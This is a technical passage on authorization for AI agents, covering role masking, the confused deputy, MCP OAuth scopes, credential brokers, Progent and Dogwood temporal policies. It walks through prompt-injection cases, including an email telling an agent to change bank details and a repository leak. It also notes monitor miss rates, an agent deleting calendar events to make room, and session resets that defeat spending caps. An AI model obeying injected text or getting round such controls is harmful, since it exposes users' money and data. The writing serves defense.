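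Even a correct identity doesn't show who is controlling the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent's credentials remain valid and pass every cryptographic check. Hundreds of copies of an agent can also run at once under the same identity and credential, so the credential may not show which copy sent a request.

### Role masking at ServiceNow

ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for internal support requests, applies an intersection rule to agents that run as a "dynamic user". According to its *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, such an agent gets only the roles that the person invoking it has and that are also on the agent's list of permitted roles.

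Masks can apply at several levels. Suppose a manager has the roles of incident editor, HR reader and administrator, and starts a workflow that permits only the first two. The workflow calls an agent whose mask permits incident editor and knowledge editor. The workflow's mask removes the administrator role, and the agent's mask then removes HR reader, leaving only incident editor. If the agent tries to open a record with a tool that requires the HR reader role, ServiceNow denies the request, although the manager could open the same record by hand.

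An administrator can instead give the agent a fixed identity, which ServiceNow calls an "AI user". The agent then has all of that identity's roles, with no mask applied. An agent with a powerful fixed identity could therefore regain roles that the workflow's mask had removed. The remaining safeguard is a separate list of who may invoke the agent, and ServiceNow warns that customers often mistake this list for a limit on what the agent can do.

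### The confused deputy

Intersection prevents Bob from using the agent's access, but a stranger could still use Bob's. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* explains the underlying problem with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file there, so the operating system let it write to any file in SYSX. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

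According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own license to write in SYSX, and could not indicate which one it was using. Checking file names in the compiler wouldn't have solved this, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some customers might legitimately write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

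An agent that reads one party's text while holding another party's authority is in a similar position. Suppose Bob asks an agent to process his email, and a message from a stranger tells it to change a supplier's bank details. If the agent complies, the payment service receives a request that both Bob and the agent are permitted to make, so the request passes the intersection check.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. It argues that each authorization decision should use a record of who delegated authority to whom and a record of where the text behind the request came from. Access checks at a service normally have only the first record, if they have either.

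A check on values can still block some of these requests. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the source code of three packages for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three could limit which tools an agent had, but by default, none checked the values in a call against a policy before running it. In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain ran a tool call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic's own program blocked the same call because the new account wasn't on the operator's list.

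The list protects the shop only if none of it comes from the model's output, since an attacker could otherwise add an account first. A small coding error also let an early version of the program accept a refund whose amount was "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number", because a simple test for whether NaN exceeds the limit is false.

### Access lists and capabilities

A LUN mask is an access list keyed to the initiator's identity. If Host A is a file server for a whole office, the array can't identify which employee caused a particular write. An employee who exploits the file server to overwrite a colleague's file gets past the mask much as Tymshare's customer got past the operating system.

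Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that identifies an object and gives its holder authority to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and supplying its name would not give access. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and access control systems are fundamentally different, so capabilities aren't just another way to record the same table of permissions.

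Bob could similarly give the agent a capability to pay one supplier's existing account. An account number in a stranger's email wouldn't authorize the agent to pay that account.

Capabilities help less if the attacker wants the agent to misuse authority that its task requires. The model still chooses when to use each capability, and hostile text can influence that choice. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a system in which a user's grant specifies the purpose, kinds of data, operations and permitted destinations, and an agent that delegates work can only narrow the grant. The paper proves that this prevents leaks to destinations outside the grant. It also proves that no monitor of this kind can prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe, unless the monitor examines the content or amount of data. For example, an agent that may read customer records and post to a public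 page could post the records there.

Anyone who holds a capability can use it, so a leaked one is dangerous. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore recommends that servers not treat possession of an identifier for work in progress, such as a shopping cart number, as proof of identity. The server should store each cart under the ID of its verified user, so that someone who guesses another customer's cart number can't access that cart.

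### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

An agent often carries its authority in an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The limits are set by scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. The token resembles a capability because whoever holds it can usually use it, but it typically permits a type of operation rather than access to one particular object.

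The Model Context Protocol (MCP) bases its authorization on version 2.1 of OAuth. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 400 million a month. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the specification released in July 2026, an agent gets access to a server as follows:

1. The client, the part of the harness that contacts MCP servers, sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find information about its authorization server, which issues tokens. It should also list the scopes that the request needs.
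2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser and specifies which MCP server it wants to use.
3. If the user approves, the authorization server issues a token for that MCP server, and the client attaches it to every request.
4. The MCP server checks that it is the token's intended audience and that the token covers the operation. If a scope is missing, the server should name it, and the client can ask for a new token.

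Because each token has one audience, a token for a calendar server doesn't work at a payroll server. An MCP server must not forward a client's token to another service. Otherwise that service might trust a token that nobody had properly checked, and might log the request under the wrong program.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and this procedure covers only servers reached over HTTP. A server that runs on the user's machine and communicates directly with the client gets its credentials from its environment instead, so it may hold a long-lived key that the procedure doesn't restrict.

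Tokens can also gain scopes as the agent works. When a client asks for an additional scope, it should request its earlier scopes again to avoid losing them. If the server's first refusal doesn't list the necessary scopes, the client normally requests every scope that the server advertises. The security guidance justifies this default by saying that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes matter and that the user can decide on the consent page. But it also warns that users decline requests with too many scopes, and advises servers to start with a few low-risk ones.

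The guidance describes a confused deputy that involves no language model. An MCP server that connects to an outside service may use a single client ID there for all its users. After a user approves that ID once, the outside service may store a cookie in the user's browser and skip the consent page in future. An attacker can then register a program with the MCP server and send the user a link. When the user opens the link, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the MCP server sends the attacker a code that can be exchanged for a token. To prevent this, the MCP server has to ask the user to consent to each program separately.

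Some servers also fail to identify the caller. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites earlier research in which MCP servers commonly reused a stored authorization for later calls, regardless of who made them.

### What a scope can't express

In *Beyond OAuth* (2026), Sharma, Jiang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers. If the user agrees, the agent's token permits a transfer of any amount to anyone. Similarly, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how permission to use a single file tool may cover both listing files and deleting them.

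A bank could define narrower scopes, such as transfers of up to $500, but it would need a separate scope for each combination of amount and recipient. No scope fixed in advance could express "a quarter of my Citi balance" either, because the amount depends on what another bank reports. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can include exact values, but Sharma and colleagues argue that the user would then have to approve every call.

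Their alternative is to send the user's task to each service involved. A language model at each service translates the task once into a formula for the expected call. Suppose the user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. If Citi reports a balance of $400 in a signed message, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi but asks the user before accepting one of $101. In tests, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 calls with altered amounts, recipients or other details.

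This result is strong, but every service would have to adopt the scheme, and the user's request has to be unambiguous. The model must also translate the request correctly. This is easier than turning prose into Cedar rules, as in Vatsa and colleagues' tests, because here each model translated a single clear task into calls to known tools.

Existing scopes can permit much more than a task requires. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analyzed the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the permissions for each operation. To read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent needs one of two scopes. One authorizes 286 operations, including changes to BigQuery data. The other is read-only but authorizes 565 operations across 27 services. Neither scope's permissions are a subset of the other's, so the principle of least privilege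 doesn't determine which one to choose.

Xu found no single smallest grant for about 30% of the tasks generated from Microsoft's table, compared with 3.2% of those based on Google's resources. Microsoft also gives each permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but permissions at the same level can differ greatly in scope. Two level 4 permissions both allow an agent to list and create certain access grants, but one covers 355 operations and the other 11.

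Agents can't reliably choose between grants themselves. When Xu asked six leading models to do so, they avoided unnecessarily large grants in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option matched or beat the model's choice on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

An agent that holds a password or token can reveal it as well as use it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who steals a token and uses it elsewhere from one who manipulates an agent into misusing its own authority.

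The first threat can be addressed with a credential broker, a separate program that holds the secret and makes authenticated requests for the agent. In the healthcare system that *Caging the Agents* describes, the agent sends a request to a broker in another container on the same machine. The broker adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the reply. Before this change, an audit had found keys in start-up scripts and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

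In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) go further by having the broker offer only specific actions, such as a web request with a fixed structure or an approved command on a remote machine. They built a prototype but give only a plan for evaluating it. In Zhou and Zhang's system, SUDP, the user approves a standardized description of one operation, and the broker carries out only that operation.

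If the agent can't read the broker's memory or files, an attacker who hijacks the agent can't copy the key and use it from another machine. The attacker can still send any request that the broker accepts. Likewise, an attacker on Host A can use the host's DH-CHAP secret through the adapter. The healthcare broker limits the rate, destination and size of requests, but a small harmful request to a permitted service would pass.

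Another defense is to make a stolen token useless by itself. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, recommends a standard called DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key and requires each request to include proof that the sender has that key. The harness keeps the key, and the model never receives it. The proof covers the type of request and the web address, but not the request's body. A valid proof therefore doesn't show that the refund amount is the one the harness approved, so the proposal has the harness freeze the complete request before checking it and then send exactly that version.

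Brokers are most useful for services that offer only one token with access to everything. Model Context Protocol's guidance lists scopes such as `full-access` among common mistakes, but a company that relies on another firm's service can't add narrower ones. The company can instead put the token in a broker that forwards only certain requests, like a switch that masks units for an array. The service still accepts anything sent with the token, so the restriction fails if the token leaks or another program has a copy. Where the service allows it, a separate account that contains only the data for the task is safer, because the limit holds even if someone steals the token.

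### Expiry, narrowing and revocation

A stolen or misused token does less harm if it expires soon. OpenAI recommends that an agent start with a token for its task and exchange it for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and action. Silverlock's example is a grant to read three named tables for ten minutes. Renewing a credential must not extend the task's maximum lifetime or restore permissions that the agent has lost.

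Software can still do a lot in ten minutes. Brooker's sample policy allows refunds of less than $500, so a hijacked agent that issued one $499 refund per second could pay out $299,400 before a ten-minute token expired. The payment service's own limits on each order matter more here than the token's lifetime.

An agent that delegates work should pass on less authority than it has. *AIP* (2026) points out that the holder of an OAuth token can't narrow it without contacting the issuer. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that use macaroons instead, a kind of token that any holder can restrict. The holder adds a condition, such as "read only", and computes a new signature from the old signature and the condition:

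new signature = HMAC(old signature, condition)

The holder of a macaroon adds a condition by using HMAC to compute a new signature from the old signature and the condition. HMAC is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The holder passes on the conditions and the new signature but not the old one. The recipient can add further conditions but can't remove the last one, because that would require the old signature. To check the macaroon, the service starts from its own secret key, repeats the calculation for each condition in turn and compares the result with the signature it received. *AIP* notes the drawback that a service needs a shared secret to check a macaroon.

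Withdrawing authority early can be harder for agents than for servers. In Hafner's storage design, a withdrawal takes effect at the server's next read. Many services accept a signed token without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. A broker can immediately stop issuing tokens, but OpenAI warns that existing ones may work until they expire or someone revokes them at the service.

Revoking an agent's token and stopping the agent are separate steps. A token the agent has already passed to another service may remain valid after the task ends, and work the agent has already started may continue after someone revokes its token. OpenAI therefore recommends doing both and then checking that the delegated work has stopped.

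People are also reluctant to revoke a broad token, since every workflow that uses it would stop. Similarly, if Alice and Bob both delegate work to a review agent and an administrator withdraws Alice's delegation, shutting off the agent would interrupt Bob's work too. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that records each delegation as a separate link and keeps the agent available while at least one independent path to it remains valid. The services that the agent uses must then know which person each request is for, or the agent could keep using Alice's authority while working for Bob.

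## How agent actions differ from block reads and writes

An array can apply LUN masking to a write without knowing what the blocks contain, because it checks only the initiator and the logical unit. The operation's name gives little basis for allowing or denying an agent's request to send mail, because whether the message is acceptable depends on who receives it and what it contains.

### A permission to send mail

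Zhou and Zhang show how a limit on mail can be lost without any component malfunctioning. A user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, and the system records a policy with that content and recipient. It then issues a credential for the mail service, but the credential contains only a general permission to send mail. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service checks that the credential is genuine and covers sending, then accepts the request because it never received the limit on the recipient.

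A policy has to express what the user meant, and the controls have to preserve that policy until the action takes place. Only the second part fails here. Zhou and Zhang write it as a condition:

α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

*P* is the approved policy, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. ℰ(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects those controls would allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example from a request to the mail service into "*S* goes to Bob". ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. The condition requires the policy to permit every effect that the controls allow. The generic credential allows delivery to Bob and the policy doesn't, so the condition fails even if the agent never writes to Bob.

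The condition works in one direction only. Controls that block all mail satisfy it, although Alice never gets the summary.

With a LUN mask, α translates very little. The administrator's policy is that Host A may use units A and B, and the array's rule names the same two units. α only replaces Host A with its WWN, which is the step an attacker can exploit.

Someone has to write the code that translates a tool call into the permissions it needs. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application supplies this translation as a function. Given a call that requests events from 1 to 31 January 2024, the calendar's function returns "read, January 2024", and AC4A compares that with the permissions the user has granted. If the function returned only "January" for a call that read events up to mid-February, AC4A would enforce the wrong limit and couldn't detect the mistake.

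Zhou and Zhang propose a fuller description of each tool, called an effect contract. It lists the resources the tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients and any changes it makes elsewhere. The check may block permitted work if the contract lists effects the tool can't produce, and may miss unauthorized behavior if the contract omits effects the tool can produce. A program could verify the whole condition only if the policy and the contracts use a suitably restricted language, α never leaves out a resource that a call might touch, and the agent can't bypass the controls.

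Whether to allow an action sometimes depends on a fact that isn't in the call. A `git push` uploads code to a repository, which is routine if the repository is private but may be a leak if it is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode that uses a classifier to review the agent's actions and checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push runs.

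A call can also go to the right place with data from a legitimate source and still be wrong. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes an agent that orders maintenance for industrial machines. Suppose the agent reports that a healthy machine has three operating cycles left. It has permission to use the tool, and the estimate doesn't come from an untrusted document, but acting on it would be expensive. The paper's monitor relies on the fact that a machine's remaining life never increases, and decreases by at most one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. If the estimate dropped from 90 cycles to 3 between readings one cycle apart, the monitor would refer it to a person. In tests with one model, an attack on the sensor readings succeeded 12% of the time against the monitor combined with a second check on the agent's decision, compared with 54% against a defensive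 prompt.

The checks don't stop an attacker who changes a field of the work order other than its urgency. Few tools' actions can be checked against a physical law, and no comparable rule could establish whether a message to Alice is the right one.

### Permissions that change during a task

A server's mask can stay the same for months, but an agent may learn what access it needs only after it has started. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email. Until the agent opens that email, it can't know that the job involves reading 20 recent messages and posting a summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

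Progent changes the agent's permissions as the task proceeds:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a first policy, which allows only a search for that email.
2. The agent finds the email. The model proposes a new policy that adds tools for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack.
3. A solver compares the two policies. The new one allows calls that the old one didn't, so it needs approval.
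4. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice. The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that recipient. The solver finds that this only removes permissions, so Progent applies it immediately.
5. One of the 20 messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver detects another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

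A policy change takes effect without approval only if the old policy already allows every call that the new one allows. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one therefore needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can shrink but not grow, whatever update the model generates.

The solver can show that a policy has expanded, but not whether the user would want it to. In the example, the legitimate expansion and the malicious one both come from the text of an email, and the approver has to tell them apart.

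Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defense and 1.0% with Progent. Progent approved every expansion automatically in that test, so the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote the policies, not the solver's guarantee. The rate was 2.5% when Progent kept the first policy throughout, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates on the benchmark were expansions, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often a real user would have to answer a prompt.

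Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's plan instead. The agent submits the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. This is harder than choosing the narrowest scope for each call, because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations accept several alternative scopes. For example, an agent can read a calendar's metadata with a scope for calendars only or with a broader read-only scope. If another call in the plan needs the broader scope anyway, requesting both is unnecessary. MiniScope therefore solves for the whole plan at once:

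minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the agent gets scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and the chosen scopes must cover every call in the plan. Each scope is weighted by the number of operations it authorizes. Xu found that many tasks have no single smallest grant, and points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its solution is unique.

The user can refuse a new scope or grant it once, for the session, or permanently. When a later request needs more access, MiniScope keeps the existing grants and looks for the smallest addition.

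In AC4A, the user can create permissions by hand or have a model draft them. If a call needs more than the user has granted, AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent has from those it needs and displays the remainder. For example, if an agent needs January and February but has only January, AC4A displays February. What happens next depends on the mode. The agent can ask the user or look for a way around the restriction, or a model can draft the missing permission for the user to confirm. In a fourth mode, YOLO, the system grants the permission without asking. Sharma and Grossman call that mode "not secure at all" apart from the log it keeps.

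The systems also differ in whether they could enforce the original limit on mail:

| System | Source of the first permissions | How permissions grow | Can it limit mail to Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model writes rules from the user's task | An approver accepts each expansion | Yes, its rules cover arguments |
| MiniScope | A solver finds scopes for the agent's plan | The user grants additional scopes | No, a scope covers operations and not their arguments |
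| AC4A | The user creates them or a model drafts them | Depends on the mode | Yes, if the mail application defines recipients as resources |

### Planning within the current grant

MiniScope minimizes the permissions for whatever plan it receives, but that plan may require more access than the task does. In Zhou and Zhang's report example, suppose the assistant plans to retrieve a larger dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Every permission may be essential to that plan, so a system given only that plan would have none to remove, even though processing the approved records locally would do the job and disclose less.

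Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for a plan that its existing permissions cover:

π ∈ Π_q(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

Π_q(*g*) is the set of plans that achieve goal *g* to at least quality *q*, *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and *G* is the set available under the current grant. If several plans in Π_q(*g*) need only permissions in *G*, the choice among them should consider each plan's access, disclosure, cost and demands on the user. If there are no such plans, the agent can propose a specific extension of the grant, offer a more limited result or ask for clarification.

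An agent may need some access just to find out which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first. For example, the agent could list the available datasets before anyone decides whether it may read them.

Agents don't reliably choose the less privileged option on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The paper proposes showing the agent a price for each permission. The agent would start with a small baseline of permissions and borrow others for limited periods, paying from a budget that refills slowly. When the budget runs out, the agent would lose everything it had borrowed.

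In a simulated example, an agent fixing a failed software build reads the code first and then borrows write access for six minutes, using 93 units of its budget in total. Borrowing read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. Whether real agents would economize this way is an open question. Even if they didn't, the budget would limit how much authority an agent could hold, provided the agent had no credentials from elsewhere.

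### Frequent prompts or wide grants

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the risk of broad permissions with a coding assistant that uses an older type of GitHub token. The assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read one repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a build, which requires write access.

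The agent could ask for permission each time, but this is a weak safeguard because of approval fatigue, the loss of attention already seen among Claude Code's users. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work with an agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

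The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if developers caught three times as many of these commands on their own projects, they would still approve more than half. Auto mode's classifier is a model, so it provides no guarantee either. In adversarial tests with the AI safety company Apollo Research, it missed 7% of attacks even after improvements.

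The wording of approval prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject many of those plans because of the software's design rather than its safety, but the difference suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to repeated requests to approve commands. This is a reason to ask users about changes to the grant, as Progent and MiniScope do, rather than about each call. Zhou and Zhang similarly suggest grouping related calls under one approval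 and explaining what additional access it would allow.

A system shouldn't treat past approvals as a guide to what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure. Software that expands an agent's permissions after 20 approvals might be relying on approvals the user gave without thinking.

Narrower permissions don't always help, because an agent can do more than the user intended without exceeding them. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a user asks an agent to find room in a calendar for a meeting. If the agent has permission to change the calendar, it may make room by deleting existing events.

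### Effects beyond the checked call

One tool call can affect systems that the enforcement point never monitors. For example, adding a guest to a calendar event may also send that guest an email. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool could start forwarding its inputs to another company without any change to its name or arguments. A gateway's rule would still match the call, even though the call would now disclose data to a new recipient.

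They suggest updating effect contracts by comparing each version of a tool's code and specification with the network traffic it produces in trial runs. When an outside company runs the service, trial runs and traffic monitoring may reveal some side effects, but knowing what happens inside the service still depends partly on trusting that company.

Delegation can also let agents exceed a user's limit. Suppose a user authorizes the purchase of one item, and the agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they can buy two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record of the remaining allowance. An agent has to check the record and reserve the purchase in one indivisible step, or both could claim the one purchase allowed.

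Retries can exceed the limit in the same way. If a request times out, the shop may or may not have processed it. Conventional software repeats the request with the same identifier so that the shop can recognize the duplicate. An agent may instead change the order or try a different tool, so the second request no longer matches the first. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the reservation until someone establishes what happened to the original request.

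Other researchers have tried to keep delegated work within the original grant. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose software fixes a ceiling for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text or tool output. Sub-agents derive their authority from that ceiling, so text planted in the repository can't influence where it is set. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for systems with several layers of agents, describes a checker that uses a model to compare each call's object, content, operation and recipient with the rule for that tool. If the model fails, the checker treats the result as uncertain and doesn't allow the call on that basis. The model receives the tool's public description and the call's arguments, but no information about the tool's hidden effects.

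### What can be undone

If Host A encrypts a logical unit, an administrator may be able to restore it from a snapshot. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the recovery must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A snapshot can meet the first requirement. Sending an email fails the third even if the sender keeps a copy, and so does stealing data from a logical unit.

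Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 for reads to R4 for actions such as sending content to outsiders. R1 requires that the original state can be restored exactly, while R2 allows a small remaining difference that the owner accepts. Sending a message to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it later, because someone may already have read it. Their software also treats any call it doesn't recognize as R4.

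In their registry of 536 tools, 203 do more than read, and 115 of those are in R4. The exact share is uncertain because the labels are drafts written with AI assistance. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the labels, also with AI assistance, and left 75 unchanged and moved 67 to a higher class.

Payments are harder to classify than messages. A refund may return the money, but it usually depends on the recipient or the payment company. An attacker who has already moved the money is unlikely to send it back. Waghmare and Sufi don't accept a refund function as proof that a payment's consequences are limited.

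Even a successful restoration can destroy data. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file from a saved copy also removed changes that someone else had made after the agent's edit. Deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that another user had added since. Restoring unit B from a snapshot could erase Host B's recent work in the same way.

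Revoking the agent's permission may not stop a request that it has already submitted, and after delivery there is nothing left to withdraw.

The most important controls on irreversible actions therefore have to work before the action happens. *Revisable by Design* (2026) recommends changing the tools so that actions are reversible by default, and postponing irreversible steps where possible. For example, a mail tool could save each message as a draft and send it only after a delay or a person's approval. Parkinson and colleagues would either ban irreversible actions or require approval for each use. They note that a disclosure can take seconds, so limiting how long an agent has access may not prevent it.

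Asking only about actions that are hard to undo would not have reduced the number of prompts in the recorded benchmark runs that Waghmare and Sufi checked. In 1,209 runs without an attack, a gate based on their classes would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. The gate covered all 29 attack actions they could identify, while the simpler rule covered 18, but all 11 additional cases depended on treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

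### When content-blind limits are enough

Blocks have meaning too, since a single write can change someone's salary or destroy the record of where a thousand files are stored. A write to a database of payment orders may cause a bank transfer an hour later. The array treats all these writes alike and still keeps Host A out of unit C.

The storage array only has to compare identifiers because an administrator has already put the payroll on one unit and the test data on another, and decided which servers need each. AC4A's checking code works in much the same way. It treats resource names as plain text and would accept a permission for the month of "Marchuary". The calendar application gives the names their meaning, and AC4A checks whether the permissions cover the request.

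Coarse limits can therefore be enough for an agent if it may treat everything inside the boundary alike, the effects stay inside, and the owner could accept the worst result. Some tasks fit this description better than others:

| Task | Coarse limit | What a compromised agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the issues in one public repository | A token that can only read that repository, and no other tools | Write a false summary |
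| Fix a failed build | A disposable copy of the code with no network access | Ruin the copy, or add harmful code that a reviewer might miss |
| Pay suppliers | A separate account that holds only this month's budget | Send the whole balance to an attacker |
| Send a summary to Alice | Permission to use the mail tool | Send anything it has read to anyone |

The payment limit may be acceptable to a company that could afford to lose the balance. It caps the loss without anyone having to judge whether a particular payment is legitimate. The mail limit is inadequate because the task needs the same tool that an attacker would use. Shi and colleagues found the same problem when they compared Progent with a defense that selects tools for each task but ignores their arguments. That defense let more attacks succeed and interfered more with the agent's ordinary work, because it could only allow or block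 a tool completely.

The company could set a better coarse limit on the mail by giving the agent a tool that delivers only to Alice, and access to only the approved records. Neither control would have to interpret the message. A compromised agent could still send Alice a false summary or the records themselves, but it couldn't email Bob or reveal anyone's salary. If the agent also needed the salary records for another part of the same task, these limits wouldn't stop it from sending them to Alice.

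## Policies that track data and earlier actions

To stop an agent from sending salary records to Alice, an enforcement point has to keep track of what the agent has already read. A storage array needs no such record to apply a LUN mask. It checks Host A's thousandth write to unit B the same way it checked the first, because the mask doesn't restrict how many writes the host makes or where the data came from. Limits on agents often depend on a total, the order of steps or the source of data, and an enforcement point can't apply them by checking each call on its own.

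### Permitted calls that add up to harm

Brooker's sample rule permits any refund below $500, so a hijacked agent can issue twenty refunds of $499 and cost the company $9,980. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes the same problem with orders that each stay below the approval threshold while nothing tracks their total against the budget. The two purchasing agents that could each buy one item exceeded their user's limit in the same way.

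Calls to different tools can also be harmful in sequence. Suppose one rule lets the agent read a file of passwords, which it needs for a test, and another lets it post to an approved website. Each rule may be reasonable, but together they let the agent publish the passwords.

A running total would catch the refunds, and a count shared by both purchasing agents would catch the second item. The passwords are harder to protect, because the enforcement point has to track where they went after the agent read them.

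### Counting earlier calls with Dogwood

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. AgentCore's policy engine records a "request" event for each call it authorizes and a "response" event when the tool succeeds. It records an "error" event if it refuses the call or the tool fails. A Dogwood rule can count these events, add up the values in one of their fields, or check whether a particular event has occurred.

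AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that forbids a transfer if it would bring the total for the last five minutes to 3,000 or more. This rule would allow six of the $499 refunds, for a total of $2,994, and refuse the seventh. But the agent could issue six more once the first six were over five minutes old. In an hour, it could issue 72 refunds worth $35,928. A longer window would reduce the loss, and AWS allows windows of up to 24 hours.

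Whether a spending cap holds also depends on which events the rule counts. InfoQ reports an example from AWS in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up responses, the total is still zero while the transfers are in progress, so the engine allows all three and $6,000 leaves the account. If the rule adds up requests, the engine refuses the third. However, a transfer that fails at the bank then still uses up part of the cap, and the agent may be unable to retry it.

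Dogwood can also compare a call with an earlier result. Another of AWS's rules permits a transfer only to an account number that a lookup tool has returned within the past hour. A similar rule could require the order date in a refund request to match the date from the order system, so that the agent couldn't make one up. But AWS's rule doesn't ensure that the account is the right one, because the agent could look up the wrong customer's account and then pay it.

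These rules apply within a session, a series of calls with the same session ID. The software that calls the gateway sets the ID, and a new ID starts with an empty history. AWS therefore warns that a limit on the number of calls is "not a security control against a determined caller". A compromised harness that sets its own session IDs could reset the refund total at any time.

AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a stronger arrangement for agents that run on AWS's own service. The application that starts the agent sets the session ID, and a signed token carries it with the agent's later calls, so the agent can't change it. AWS recommends a new session for each conversation, but a company can use one fixed ID per user to enforce a daily budget. The gateway also has separate rate limits for each user, which apply regardless of session. They limit requests, model usage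 and connection time, but not dollars spent.

The two purchasing agents would share a count only if their calls belonged to the same session and went through the same gateway, because every Dogwood condition has to name the gateway handling the current request. Sessions also don't extend across AWS accounts or regions, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. An administrator can reset a total by accident, because adding or changing a temporal rule ends the active sessions and the new ones begin with no history. Some research systems keep longer records. Zhou and Zhang mention GAAP, which keeps its history of disclosures from one task to the next.

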